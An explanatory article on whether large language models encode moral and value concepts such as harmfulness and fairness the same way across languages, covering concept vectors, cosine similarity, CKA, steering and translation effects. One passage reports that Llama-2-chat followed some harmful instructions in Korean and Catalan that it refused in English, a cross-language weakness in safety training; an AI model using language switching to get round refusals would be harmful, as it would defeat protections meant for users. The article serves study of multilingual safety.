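# Whether large language models represent moral and value concepts consistently across languages

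## What it means for a model to hold one moral concept in many languages

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Many work in dozens of languages, and much of what people ask them involves moral judgments, such as whether a request is dangerous or a remark about a group of people is fair. A model converts text in every language into numbers in one common format, so researchers can ask whether a concept such as fairness or harmfulness takes the same numerical form in every language, or whether the model has learned a separate and perhaps poorer version for each.

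Developers train models to refuse harmful requests in far fewer languages than people use. Meta's Llama-3.1, for example, had such training in eight. Schut, Gal and Farquhar warn in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) that if a model's internal representations differ between languages, developers may have to repeat that training for each language.

### From text to hidden states

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2, the Meta model family on which researchers made many of the first measurements, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. The smallest Llama-2 model uses 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers, and the largest uses 8,192 numbers and 80 layers. Each layer adds an adjustment to the list based on the token's own numbers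 and those of the tokens before it. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer, sometimes called its activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A model's hidden state is a list of numbers that has the same length at every layer, as Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. A researcher can therefore measure the distance between the hidden states for a Finnish sentence and its English translation at any layer.

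The corrections that the layers make come from training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token in a very large body of text and adjust its internal settings to improve its predictions. Later, safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The pretraining text is usually very uneven across languages. Llama-2's was 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese, though even the Chinese share came to 2.6 billion of the two trillion tokens.

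A high-resource language has a lot of text in the training data, and a low-resource language has little. Researchers divide the two differently. Schut and colleagues count Dutch and Chinese as lower-resource for most of their models. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) counts Estonian and Finnish as low-resource, at around 1% each of the training data for EuroLLM, an open model for mainly European languages. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) goes as low as Chichewa, at 0.00007% of the training data for the multilingual BLOOMZ models. A result for "low-resource languages" in one study may therefore not hold for the languages in another.

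Small languages, and some large ones, have a second disadvantage, which is that the model's vocabulary splits their words into more tokens. Schut and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x22B needed an average of 1.31 tokens per English word and 3.52 per Mandarin word on a list of common words. The early layers have to combine these tokens before they can process the meaning. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) saw this with Arabic in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, even though they had built their vocabulary from equal amounts of text in five languages.

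### A concept as a direction

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the step from one point to another has a direction. Much of the research on concepts inside models assumes that a direction in this space can represent an abstract concept.

Xu and colleagues illustrate how to compute a concept vector with two requests, one for a tutorial on how to make a breakfast and the other, otherwise worded identically, for a tutorial on how to make a bomb. A researcher feeds both to the model, takes the hidden state of the last token in each, and subtracts the bomb request's state from the breakfast request's. The difference from a single pair contains a lot of information about breakfasts. Averaging the differences over many pairs on different subjects tends to cancel what is specific to each pair, and the result is the concept vector, which points from harmful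 towards harmless.

A researcher can use the arrow to read the concept out of the model, by checking which of two new requests lies further along it. The researcher can also add the arrow to the hidden states, or remove it, while the model is running, and see whether the answer changes. This is called steering, and it is the stronger test, because an arrow can separate harmful from harmless text without influencing what the model writes. Neither use proves that the arrow captures only harmfulness, since it captures whatever the example pairs have in common.

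### Three questions that come apart

A researcher who translates the breakfast-and-bomb pairs into Finnish can ask three questions. The first is whether harmfulness is readable in Finnish at all, so that an arrow built from Finnish pairs puts new Finnish pairs in the right order. The second is whether the Finnish arrow has the same form as the English one, which in practice means that the two point the same way. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. The third is whether the model reaches the same verdict in both languages, for example whether it refuses the bomb request in Finnish as it does in English, or judges a moral dilemma the same way in both.

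The same model can pass one of these three tests and fail another, though people often take an answer to one as an answer to all. A concept can be readable in two languages without having a shared form, since the model could have two unrelated arrows that each work well in their own language. Xu and colleagues found a partial case of this in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat, the variety of Llama-2 with safety training. Averaged over the seven value concepts they studied, the model separated the test pairs well in every language that they knew to be in its training data. But its English arrows differed somewhat from those of the other languages, which resembled each other more.

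Finding a value concept in a model's hidden states also does not show that the model will act on it. The largest Llama-2-chat followed none of the harmful test instructions in English, but it followed 20% of the same instructions in Korean and 27% in Catalan. Xu and colleagues could read value concepts from its hidden states in both of those languages. Behavior could differ in this way even if the vectors for a concept matched perfectly across languages. Schut and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on grammar, distinguish the concepts a model encodes from those it uses when it generates text. A concept can be present in a middle layer without later layers using it.

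A model can also give matching responses in two languages without holding the same moral concept in both. If it refused every request in Swahili, even one about breakfast, it would match its English refusal to help build a bomb but have no working concept of harm in Swahili. Someone who saw only its refusals of dangerous requests would conclude that it was consistent.

### The shared space in the middle layers

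Whether moral concepts share a form across languages is part of a broader question about concepts in general. There is much more evidence on the broader question, nearly all of it about ordinary words and sentences. The idea of a shared form predates chatbots. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) traces it to mBERT, a multilingual model that could perform a task in one language after learning it in another, even though its developers had never given it texts paired with their translations. The paper describes the resulting representation space as partly common to all languages and partly specific to each.

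Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested the idea on newer models with 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. Because the hidden states of unrelated sentences can also have high cosine similarity, they subtracted the average similarity of sentences that did not match from that of the translation pairs. The difference was largest in the middle layers. Near the input and the output, hidden states depend more on the particular language.

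Harrasse and colleagues tested whether this pattern is a by-product of English dominating the training data. They trained small models, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the English share from 90% down to 20%. They broke each layer's computation into many features and measured how evenly each feature responded to the five languages. In every mixture the middle layers were the most multilingual. Another model, trained on equal parts of the other four languages without English, showed the same rise and fall across layers, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. The pattern did not appear in models with only four layers, so some depth seems necessary. These models are tiny, but the researchers saw the same pattern in a Llama model with a billion parameters.

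Similarity alone does not show that a model uses the common space. To test whether it does, researchers swap hidden states between prompts. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) applied this technique to translation. In an example from Körner and colleagues, the model is about to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. Partway through, the researchers overwrite its hidden states with an average from other prompts, in which the model was translating "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. If it now writes "moulin", the French for "mill", the average must have represented the concept of a mill in a form the model could express in French, even though none of those prompts involved French.

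Körner and colleagues ran this test on 26 snapshots of EuroLLM's smallest version, taken over the course of pretraining. From early in training, the model expressed the swapped-in concept at least as accurately as it translated the word normally for most language pairs. How well a language fitted the shared space depended on its share of the training data. Welsh and Swahili, which were absent from the training text, mostly failed even in ordinary translation, while Cantonese, also absent, did fairly well, probably because it resembles Mandarin. They also read the outputs by hand and found that some apparent gains arose because the swap led the model to translate words it would otherwise have copied.

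Two other studies from 2026 qualify these findings. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* reports that the correct answer to a problem emerges through the layers in much the same way in every language, but earlier and more reliably in high-resource ones. *Double Trouble* compares models trained on English alone with models trained on English and one other language. In all 32 comparisons, adding the second language changed where English concepts lay in relation to each other, by more than chance differences between training runs could explain.

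### Whether models work in English

If languages share a representation in the middle layers, that representation may be neutral between them or closer to one of them. Serious debate about this began with Wendler and colleagues, who asked Llama-2 to translate single words, such as the French "fleur" (flower) into Chinese. They used the logit lens, which takes the step that normally turns the final hidden state into a word and applies it to the hidden states of earlier layers. In the 80-layer version of Llama-2, the first 40 layers yielded nothing sensible. From layer 41 to 70, the leading candidate was the English word "flower", and in the last ten layers it was the Chinese word.

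Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model works with abstract concepts, rather than translating its input into English, processing it there, and translating back. Most of what the middle hidden states contain does not affect the choice of the next word, and the logit lens cannot detect it. They suggested that the concepts lie nearer to English words because English dominated the training. Results from Wu and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. In Baichuan-2, whose training text is mainly Chinese, the middle layers leaned towards Chinese even when the input was English. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix, they leaned towards no clear language.

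Schut and colleagues went further, arguing that models mainly choose meanings in a representation space centred on English. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and counted how often a word's English equivalent appeared in the middle layers before the word itself. The Mandarin figures are the easiest to interpret because no Mandarin word on their list is spelled like an English one. The English equivalent appeared first 71% of the time in Gemma-2-27b, for which they list English as the only training language, and 41% of the time in Aya-23-35B, which covers 23 languages. This happened for most nouns and verbs, but often not for small grammatical words. Steering vectors built from English text also changed the output more successfully than vectors built from text in the language the model was writing. If the space were language-neutral, the source language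 should have made little difference.

Schut and colleagues also built a vector for each of a list of everyday topics in each language, and the vectors for the same topic had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 across languages. That is an angle of roughly 37 degrees, in a space where two random vectors would be almost at right angles. Someone who believes in universal concepts could cite this closeness as evidence, but Schut and colleagues stress the remaining difference, part of which they trace to the language of the source text. The topics were words like "bus", "animal" and "money". The nearest to a moral term was the pair "good" and "bad", and "good" included "delicious". All five languages also have plenty of text by world standards. The figure therefore shows how similar the vectors for a well-shared concept are in large languages, and it would be a mistake to assume the same similarity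 for deontology in Chichewa.

Two years after the Llama-2 experiments, *Shared Doubt* (2026) finds no consensus on whether models map other languages onto a particular language or onto a region that belongs to none. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, suggest that the disagreement is partly due to the methods used. They applied several methods to the same hidden states in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens indicated a large role for English. A method that ignores output words, and instead finds the language whose typical hidden states are most similar to a given one, indicated a much smaller role. Nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly, so there is no way yet to tell which method is right.

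Xu and colleagues found that Llama-2's English vectors for value concepts lie somewhat apart from those of other languages. If the model handled morality in English, its English vectors should lie closest to the others. The choice of method may explain this result, because comparing vectors and reading through the logit lens pick up different properties of a hidden state, and a model can lean towards English on one and away from it on the other.

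## How a value concept is extracted and compared across languages

Xu and colleagues ran all seven of their value concepts through the same short series of calculations, which requires nothing harder than averaging and multiplying. Researchers still use its central step. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) applied it to 1,036 concepts in *From Stories to Features*. Several steps involve a choice, and some of those choices can make two languages look more or less alike than they are.

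### From text pairs to a concept vector

The procedure starts with pairs of texts, one positive and one negative, like the breakfast and bomb requests. The dataset treats fairness as the absence of a stereotype, so in one fairness pair the positive text has a mother doing yardwork outside and the negative text has her cooking in the kitchen. Xu and colleagues had 4,229 pairs for fairness, 512 for harmfulness and 22,818 for utilitarianism. They machine-translated each pair from English into 15 other languages, which keeps the content roughly constant but introduces other problems. They built the vectors from 80% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

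The researcher records the hidden state of each text's last token at every layer, because only that token's state can reflect the whole text. In symbols, the concept vector **v** is

v = (1/N) × Σ (r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the last-token hidden states of the positive and negative texts in a pair, N is the number of training pairs, and Σ is the sum over those pairs. Each combination of concept, language and layer has its own vector. For Llama-2-chat-7B, seven concepts in 16 languages at 32 layers make 3,584 vectors.

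To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a model has three numbers per hidden state instead of 4,096. Two English fairness pairs give the differences (4, 0, 1) and (2, 2, −1). Their average, (3, 1, 0), is the model's fairness vector for English. Its third number is zero because the 1 and −1 cancel out. Two Swahili pairs give the differences (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), so the fairness vector for Swahili is (2, 2, 1).

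### Testing a vector and lending it to another language

To test a vector, the researcher takes a new pair and computes the dot product of the vector with each hidden state, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The pair counts as a success if the positive text scores higher:

v · r₊ > v · r₋, which is the same as v · (r₊ − r₋) > 0

Recognition accuracy is the number of successes divided by the number of test pairs. Suppose the fair text in a new Swahili pair has the hidden state (4, 3, 1) and the unfair one has (5, 1, 0). Their dot products with the Swahili vector, (2, 2, 1), are 15 and 12, so the fair text correctly scores higher, by 3. The shortcut of taking the dot product of the vector with the difference between the two states, (−1, 2, 1), also gives 3.

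This test is lenient because it only requires identifying the fairer of two matched texts, so the researcher doesn't need to find a score that separates fair texts from unfair ones. Xu and colleagues counted a concept as encoded if the model scored above 65%.

For cross-lingual consistency, they compare the vectors themselves using cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors:

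cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. The English and Swahili vectors have a dot product of 8 and lengths of about 3.16 and 3, so their cosine is 0.84.

Cross-lingual transfer combines the two ideas. The researcher takes a vector from language A, uses it to order the test pairs of language B, and compares the resulting accuracy with what B's own vector achieves. Transfer succeeds if

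Acc(A→B) ≥ Acc(B)

In the example, the English vector gives the fair Swahili text a score of 15 and the unfair one 16. The margin is −1, so the English vector ranks the pair wrongly, even though it is very similar to the Swahili vector, which ranked it correctly. This happens because the two texts differ mainly in the second and third numbers, which the English vector weights lightly, and differ in the wrong direction in the first, which it weights heavily. A cosine measures how well two vectors agree over the whole space, but whether a vector from one language works in another depends on the directions in which the second language's texts vary.

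The opposite mismatch between accuracy and direction also occurs in real models, where two vectors for the same concept can both separate texts well but point in different directions. Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models write stories that show a concept or its opposite, and built vectors from as few as eight stories per side. These vectors separated new stories well, with a median chance of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, that a story showing the concept scored above one showing its opposite. Guessing would give 0.5. Yet two vectors for the same concept, each built from its own eight stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. A space with thousands of dimensions has many directions that separate the same two groups of texts, so a concept can be detected in two languages without having the same direction in both.

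### What a high cosine is worth

The cosine between two fairness vectors should be compared with the cosines between different value concepts, which can be well above the near-zero cosines of random directions. Suppose the imaginary model also has an English truthfulness vector, (1, 3, 0). Its cosine with English fairness is 0.60, so the 0.84 between the English and Swahili fairness vectors is weaker evidence of a match than it seemed. The truthfulness vector also has a cosine of 0.84 with Swahili fairness, and it puts the Swahili test pair in the right order by a margin of 5. Nobody could tell from this evidence which of the two English concepts the Swahili vector matches.

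Xu and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing vectors for different concepts, within English and between English and French. Averaged over concepts, the cosines were:

| Model | Same concept, English and French | Different concepts, English and French | Different concepts, both English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-chat-7B | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| BLOOMZ-7B1 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

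Unlike the imaginary vectors, the real ones pass this test, since French fairness is much closer to English fairness than to the other English concepts. Judging by the table, a cosine of 0.5 between fairness in English and in some smaller language would mean the two vectors were no more similar than those for any two different value concepts. Different concepts are probably this similar because all seven sets of pairs contrast something acceptable with something objectionable, so every vector contains some general sense of good and bad, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

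Researchers who compare whole sentences take a similar precaution, as Wu and colleagues did with their Chinese translations. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) uses 50 random English sentences as a baseline for each Finnish sentence. The equivalent for value concepts would be a different-concept baseline for every pair of languages. The table has one only for English and French, which are related languages with plenty of text.

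The top of the scale also needs a reference point, because two vectors for the same concept in the same language won't reach a cosine of 1 if they come from different examples. Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 between two such vectors with 128 stories per side, and above 0.99 with 500. The vectors for egoism against altruism, truthfulness against lying, and loyalty against betrayal were among the slowest 5% of the 1,036 concepts to stabilize as stories were added, in every model tested. The slow concepts tended to be those whose two sides use similar words. Xu and colleagues had 409 training pairs for harmfulness, so some of the gap between languages could be sampling noise. It is probably a small part, because their vectors in different languages come from translations of the same pairs and so share much of that noise.

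Scherbakov and colleagues used the same stories to compare the effect of changing the language with the effect of other changes. The stories cover five languages (English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German) and ten genres, and were written by two language models. The researchers built a vector from all groups but one and compared it with a vector from the group they had left out. The cosine was about 0.95 when they left out a language, 0.92 for a genre and 0.87 for one of the models. Sampling noise can't explain the low figure for the models, since each wrote more stories than there were in any one language. So a difference of 0.05 between two languages is smaller than the difference made by changing the model that writes the stories, at least among these five large languages.

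### Accuracy from the best layer

Each layer has its own vector and therefore its own accuracy, and Xu and colleagues generally report the highest. They choose the best layer by its accuracy on the test pairs themselves, so luck raises the reported figures somewhat. On the 103 test pairs for harmfulness, a vector performing at chance would average 50%, but the best of 32 such vectors, one per layer, would reach roughly 60% if the layers were independent. On the 846 test pairs for fairness, the best would reach roughly 54%. Neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so the real effect is smaller.

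Choosing the best layer on the same pairs used to measure accuracy can inflate the score. The effect is too small to cast doubt on an accuracy of 95%, but it matters for languages that score just above chance. It also slightly favors large models, because a model with 80 layers is more likely than one with 32 to have a layer that scores well by luck. Choosing the layer on a separate set of pairs would solve the problem. Scherbakov and colleagues reduce it by using a single layer per model for all their concepts.

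### The bias in the transfer test

Whether a transfer counts as successful depends heavily on how accurate the target language's own vector is. If an English vector puts 97% of Finnish pairs in the right order and the Finnish vector 98%, the transfer counts as a failure. If an English vector puts 61% of Chichewa pairs in the right order and the Chichewa vector 60%, the transfer counts as a success, although the English vector was far more useful in Finnish. Where the target language's own vector is 100% accurate, as it is for harmfulness in most of the languages that Llama-2-chat-7B was trained on, a vector from another language can at best match it.

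The rule therefore tends to produce one-way transfer from strong languages to weak ones, which is one of the main patterns that Xu and colleagues report. They acknowledge the risk and checked how often transfer succeeded in each direction. Their figures work out to these success rates:

| Model | Vector from the more accurate language | Vector from the less accurate language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 55% | 6% |
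| Qwen-chat-7B | 61% | 15% |
| BLOOMZ-7B1 | 68% | 33% |

Xu and colleagues point out that a vector from the more accurate language still fails in many cases, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation. They are right, but the bias remains, because the rule alone would produce this kind of difference between the two columns. They leave a better test to future work. One option is to report the borrowed vector's raw accuracy next to that of the target language's own vector, as Scherbakov and colleagues do for their five languages. They found that a vector built without any stories in a language separated that language's stories almost perfectly, and that the language's own vector had no advantage when both were trained on the same number of stories.

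### Crowding in low-resource languages

Comparisons with low-resource languages are also difficult because a model spreads some languages more widely than others over its representation space. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) fed the same sentences in 30 languages to nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. At each layer, they averaged the cosine similarity between hidden states over 1,000 random pairs of tokens from the same language. A high average means the language's tokens are crowded into a narrow region.

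The developers of these models don't publish their training data, so Meyer and Buys ranked the languages by how much text each has in a large public web collection. They class Swahili as medium-resource, and Wolof and Ewe as very low-resource. In most layers, languages with less text were more crowded. Halfway through the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between the amount of text and the cosine was −0.85 or stronger, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking. The Gemma models fitted this pattern less well, and a quarter of the way through them the correlation was positive. Amharic was also an exception, probably because it was the only one of the 30 languages not in Latin script.

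It is unclear how crowding affects concept vectors, because Meyer and Buys measured ordinary hidden states, in models without safety training. Subtracting the negative text's hidden state from the positive one's removes whatever they share, including any offset common to the whole language, so crowded tokens don't necessarily produce similar concept vectors. The greater worry is a language whose hidden states vary along only a few directions, because the differences could then point in only a few directions too, and vectors for unrelated concepts would look alike. Meyer and Buys measured this separately and found that it was linked to the amount of text in the model's final layers, but not consistently in the middle layers, where value concepts are easiest to read.

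Crowding could also lower the cosine between languages. If fair and unfair texts in Wolof lie very close together, noise makes up more of the difference between them, and the Wolof vector will have a lower cosine with the English one even if the model has the same concept in both languages. Researchers can't tell which effect is larger without a different-concept baseline for each small language. For now, a low cosine for a low-resource language is weaker evidence of a separate concept than the same figure would be for French.

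### Other ways of measuring a concept

Another way to find a direction is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) mostly applied it to the differences between paired hidden states, then scored new texts with a dot product, as above. Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so a researcher has to check afterwards which end of the direction corresponds to fairness. Xu and colleagues, who extended this approach to other languages, found that the two methods were almost equally accurate on deontology in Llama-2-chat-7B, averaging 88.2% over 12 languages for the mean difference and 87.6% for principal component analysis.

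Researchers also vary the model's input. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes a common technique in which each text is wrapped in a prompt about how much of the concept it contains. In a comparison between languages, this prompt also has to be translated, including the name of the concept.

A probe computes the score w · h + b for a hidden state h and converts it into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until positive texts get high probabilities and negative texts get low ones. The weights w then serve as the concept's direction. Because training uses any difference that helps separate the two groups, this direction may reflect one that the model itself does not use.

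*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares how well directions from several methods can make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. Its score, out of 100, combines whether the answer is in the right language with whether it is relevant. Averaged over 32 languages, the mean difference scored 84.5 and the probe 48.6, though the mean difference scored only 49.8 for Swahili. These results give some reason to prefer the mean difference, but the ranking may not hold for value concepts such as fairness, which are much less concrete than the language of an answer.

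Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, does without a concept vector. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The researcher feeds the same texts to a model in two languages and makes a table for each language of how similar every text is to every other text. CKA measures how well the two tables match, from 0 to 1. If F and G hold the hidden states for the two languages, with one row per text, the tables are K = FFᵀ and L = GGᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. After centring, which removes the averages,

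CKA = Σ KL / √(Σ K² × Σ L²)

with each sum running over all the matching entries in the tables. This is the cosine formula again, with tables in place of vectors.

Rotating all the hidden states of one language together leaves its table unchanged, so it leaves CKA unchanged too. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) lists this among CKA's properties. Two languages could therefore have a CKA of 1 while their fairness vectors are at right angles, which would make the English vector useless in the other language. A high CKA does carry some information about content, since according to *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024), it can be understood as agreement between the best linear readouts from the two sets of hidden states. But it is a single number for a whole collection of texts, so it can't show whether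 fairness in particular matches. Kornblith and colleagues themselves called measuring similarity between representations "an ill-defined problem".

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, used dictionaries of 8,192 to 12,288 features, with at most 128 active at a time. They measured the share of active features that two languages had in common when a model solved the same school mathematics problem in both. The share was 87% to 96% in Gemma-3-4B and 4% to 6% in Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size.

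With this method, researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance, but they have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. Scherbakov and colleagues cite growing evidence that the features often don't match those a model uses, so they went back to averaging differences.

### Why similar geometry may not mean the same function

All these measures describe where hidden states lie. A direction's effect depends on the later layers, which respond strongly to some parts of a hidden state and ignore others. Suppose the layer that determines whether the imaginary model refuses responds only to the third number. Adding the Swahili fairness vector (2, 2, 1) to the hidden states then changes the decision, while adding the English vector (3, 1, 0) has no effect, even though their cosine is 0.84. Now suppose the layer responds instead to the sum of the first two numbers. The English fairness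 and truthfulness vectors each add 4 to that sum, so they have the same effect even though their cosine is only 0.60.

The same mismatch can occur in real networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes an experiment in which researchers altered a network's hidden states to produce CKA values between its layers that they had chosen beforehand, while hardly changing the network's behavior.

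Bogdanov and Huang tested the link between geometry and function across languages. While a model worked on a problem in one language, they took the features that were also active in another language, replaced their values with those from the other language, and measured how much the model's prediction of the next token changed. If the features function the same way in both languages, the swap should change the prediction little. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with a version they trained to give similar features to the same problem in every language. This training raised CKA in nearly every layer of all five models. It also reduced the disruption per swapped feature in all 25 layers tested in the two Qwen models, but in none of the 16 tested in Gemma. In Llama, it reduced the disruption in only 7 of 17 layers, even though Llama had the largest rise in CKA.

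The models were small, and the test covered only mathematics problems that a model had solved correctly in all six languages, all of which have plenty of text. These conditions favor finding shared features that function the same way in each language. In Gemma, the languages shared about 90% of their active features without any special training. Even so, swapping the values of those features changed the model's most likely next token in 18% to 63% of runs, depending on the layer.

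## What the translated test sentences measure

A concept vector captures whatever its example pairs have in common, so the pairs show what it represents better than a name like "fairness" or "deontology" does. Xu and colleagues took their pairs from five public English datasets and translated them into the other 15 languages, including French, Chinese, Tamil and Chichewa, with Google Translate. In several of the datasets, the contrast within the pairs is narrower than the concept's name suggests, and translation can change it further.

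### The pairs behind the seven concepts

Commonsense morality, deontology and utilitarianism come from ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral scenarios that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. Fairness comes from StereoSet, a test for stereotypes in language models, and truthfulness from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with correct and incorrect answers. For toxicity the source is RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments from English web pages with a toxicity score for each, and for harmfulness it is AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions. These are shortened examples:

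| Concept | Positive text | Negative text | What the pairs contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | I exposed an employee who spread fake news | I covered up for the employee | Acceptable and unacceptable acts |
| Deontology | As a bus driver, I should drive safely | As a bus driver, I should leave passengers behind if I'm late | Reasonable and unreasonable duties or excuses |
| Utilitarianism | We got free milkshakes | I bought a giant cream cheese shake | More and less pleasant events |
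| Fairness | The mother is doing yardwork | The mother is cooking | Breaking and fitting a stereotype |
| Truthfulness | Montreal gets more rain than Seattle | It's always raining in Seattle | Correct and incorrect answers |
| Toxicity | A neutral sentence fragment | A string of swear words | Low and high toxicity scores |
| Harmfulness | A question about grouping customers | A request for a script that attacks software | Harmless and harmful requests |

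The commonsense morality pairs match their name most closely. The two texts in each pair share most of their words but differ in whether most readers would approve of what the narrator did.

Deontology is the view that rules and duties make an act right or wrong whatever its consequences. The deontology pairs only test whether a duty suits a person's role or whether an excuse for refusing a request is reasonable. A utilitarian would also want the bus driver to drive safely. Utilitarianism judges an act by how much well-being it produces, but the ETHICS pairs for it only rank two events by how pleasant they are. Nobody in the milkshake pair does anything right or wrong, so "pleasantness" would be a more accurate name for the vector.

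The mismatch is probably worst for fairness. Xu and colleagues define it as impartial treatment of people whatever their race, gender, age, religion or class, but a sentence about a mother cooking in her kitchen only fits a stereotype and doesn't describe unfair treatment. The fairness vector may therefore represent the breaking of stereotypes, or even just surprise, since the stereotypical sentence is often the more predictable of the two.

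Ordering the truthfulness pairs correctly requires factual knowledge. A model that hasn't learned how much it rains in Montreal may put the Seattle pair in the wrong order, and that error is weak evidence about whether it has a concept of truth. If it can recall fewer facts in Swahili than in English, its truthfulness score will be lower in Swahili for that reason alone.

In the toxicity and harmfulness data, the two texts of a pair can be on unrelated subjects. The breakfast and bomb requests that illustrate the method are almost identical, but the harmfulness example in the table pairs a marketing question with a request for a hacking tool. A vector could separate such pairs by representing the topic of computer crime, without representing anything about harm. Harmfulness and toxicity were among the four concepts that Llama-2-chat-13B separated most easily in English. The other two, commonsense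 morality and deontology, have much more closely matched examples, so differences in topic can't fully explain the result. Researchers could test for the effect of topic with harmless requests on the same subjects, such as a request for a script that repairs a software vulnerability.

Every language gets translations of the same pairs, so most of these problems don't create differences between languages, but they do change what a high cosine means. If the French and English fairness vectors match, the model treats stereotypes about mothers similarly in the two languages, which is quite different from having the same idea of fairness.

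### What translation may add or remove

Xu and colleagues call machine translation the major limitation of their work, but they argue that translation errors have little effect on their conclusions. They were looking for patterns across many concepts, languages and models, rather than high performance in any one language, and such patterns should still appear if similar noise affects every language.

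The noise is unlikely to be similar across languages, however. Translation systems, like language models, learn from text and tend to do worse in languages that have little of it. Translation errors are therefore most common in the languages where the models are also weakest, and a low score in Chichewa could come from either the translation or the model. The amount of meaning lost also varies among widely spoken languages. For *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), researchers used a system called SeamlessM4T to translate an English dictionary of moral words into five languages and back. The cosine similarity in meaning between the original and the returned version averaged 0.81 for Hindi, 0.78 for Russian, 0.76 for Spanish, 0.74 for Chinese and 0.68 for Arabic. Isolated words are harder to translate than sentences, and translating back into English adds errors of its own, so the sentences that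 Xu and colleagues used probably lost less meaning than these figures suggest.

The paper's results are a better defense of the translations than the one it offers. All the models read the same translations, so if one model does well in a language, the translation must have preserved at least that much of the contrast. On deontology, Llama-2-chat-7B ordered 65% of the Tamil pairs correctly, while BLOOMZ-7B1, which had Tamil in its training data, ordered 84% correctly. In Finnish, which was in Llama-2's training data but not in BLOOMZ's, Llama-2 scored 83% and BLOOMZ 64%. Poor translation can't explain those gaps. The defense is weaker for Chichewa, where the best of the nine models scored only 73%, because either the model or the translation could be responsible.

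Even an error-free translation can carry traces of the original's wording and sentence structure, which linguists call translationese. Xu and colleagues reply that translationese should make the other languages look more like English, yet the English vectors in Llama-2-chat-7B still differ from the rest. This is a good argument that the differences they found are real, but translationese may still have raised the similarities, such as the cosine of 0.95 between English and French.

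English is the only one of the 16 languages whose text didn't come from Google Translate. If translated texts share traits across languages, these could make the 15 translated vectors resemble each other more than the English one, which is roughly the pattern in Llama-2. The effect is probably small, since only a trait that affects the two sides of a pair differently, such as a tendency to soften insults, would remain after the subtraction. BLOOMZ-7B1 was also given the same translations, yet its English vectors resemble those of most other well-represented languages. Translating the English pairs into French and back would test this directly, by showing how far the English vector moves.

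Xu and colleagues concede that translation can lose cultural meaning and leave the problem for later work. Their example is deontology, since some cultures stress individual responsibility and others social obligations. They suggest using their method to study such differences, because an English vector may make errors in another language where the values differ. This would be difficult with translated pairs, because the labels also come from English. If an English vector puts a Korean pair in the "wrong" order, the cause could be a Korean view of duty, a bad translation, or a model with weak Korean. Korean speakers would have to relabel the pairs before anyone could tell which.

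### A test on 50,000 social media posts

In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) directly measured how much moral content translation preserves. The study used 17,886 Reddit posts and 33,858 tweets in English, on subjects from personal quarrels and French politics to Black Lives Matter and Hurricane Sandy. Trained annotators had already marked which moral foundations each post expressed, if any. These foundations are five categories of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Skórski used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate all the posts and tweets into Polish.

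Skórski compared the two versions using LaBSE, an encoder that turns sentences in many languages into comparable vectors. The average cosine between a post and its translation was 0.89, against about 0.30 for random pairs. CKA, which compares the pattern of similarities between posts across the two versions, was 0.86. Claude Sonnet also graded about 200 translations from each of the ten groups of posts and found no problems in 94.6%. This is weaker evidence because the grader came from the same model family as the translator.

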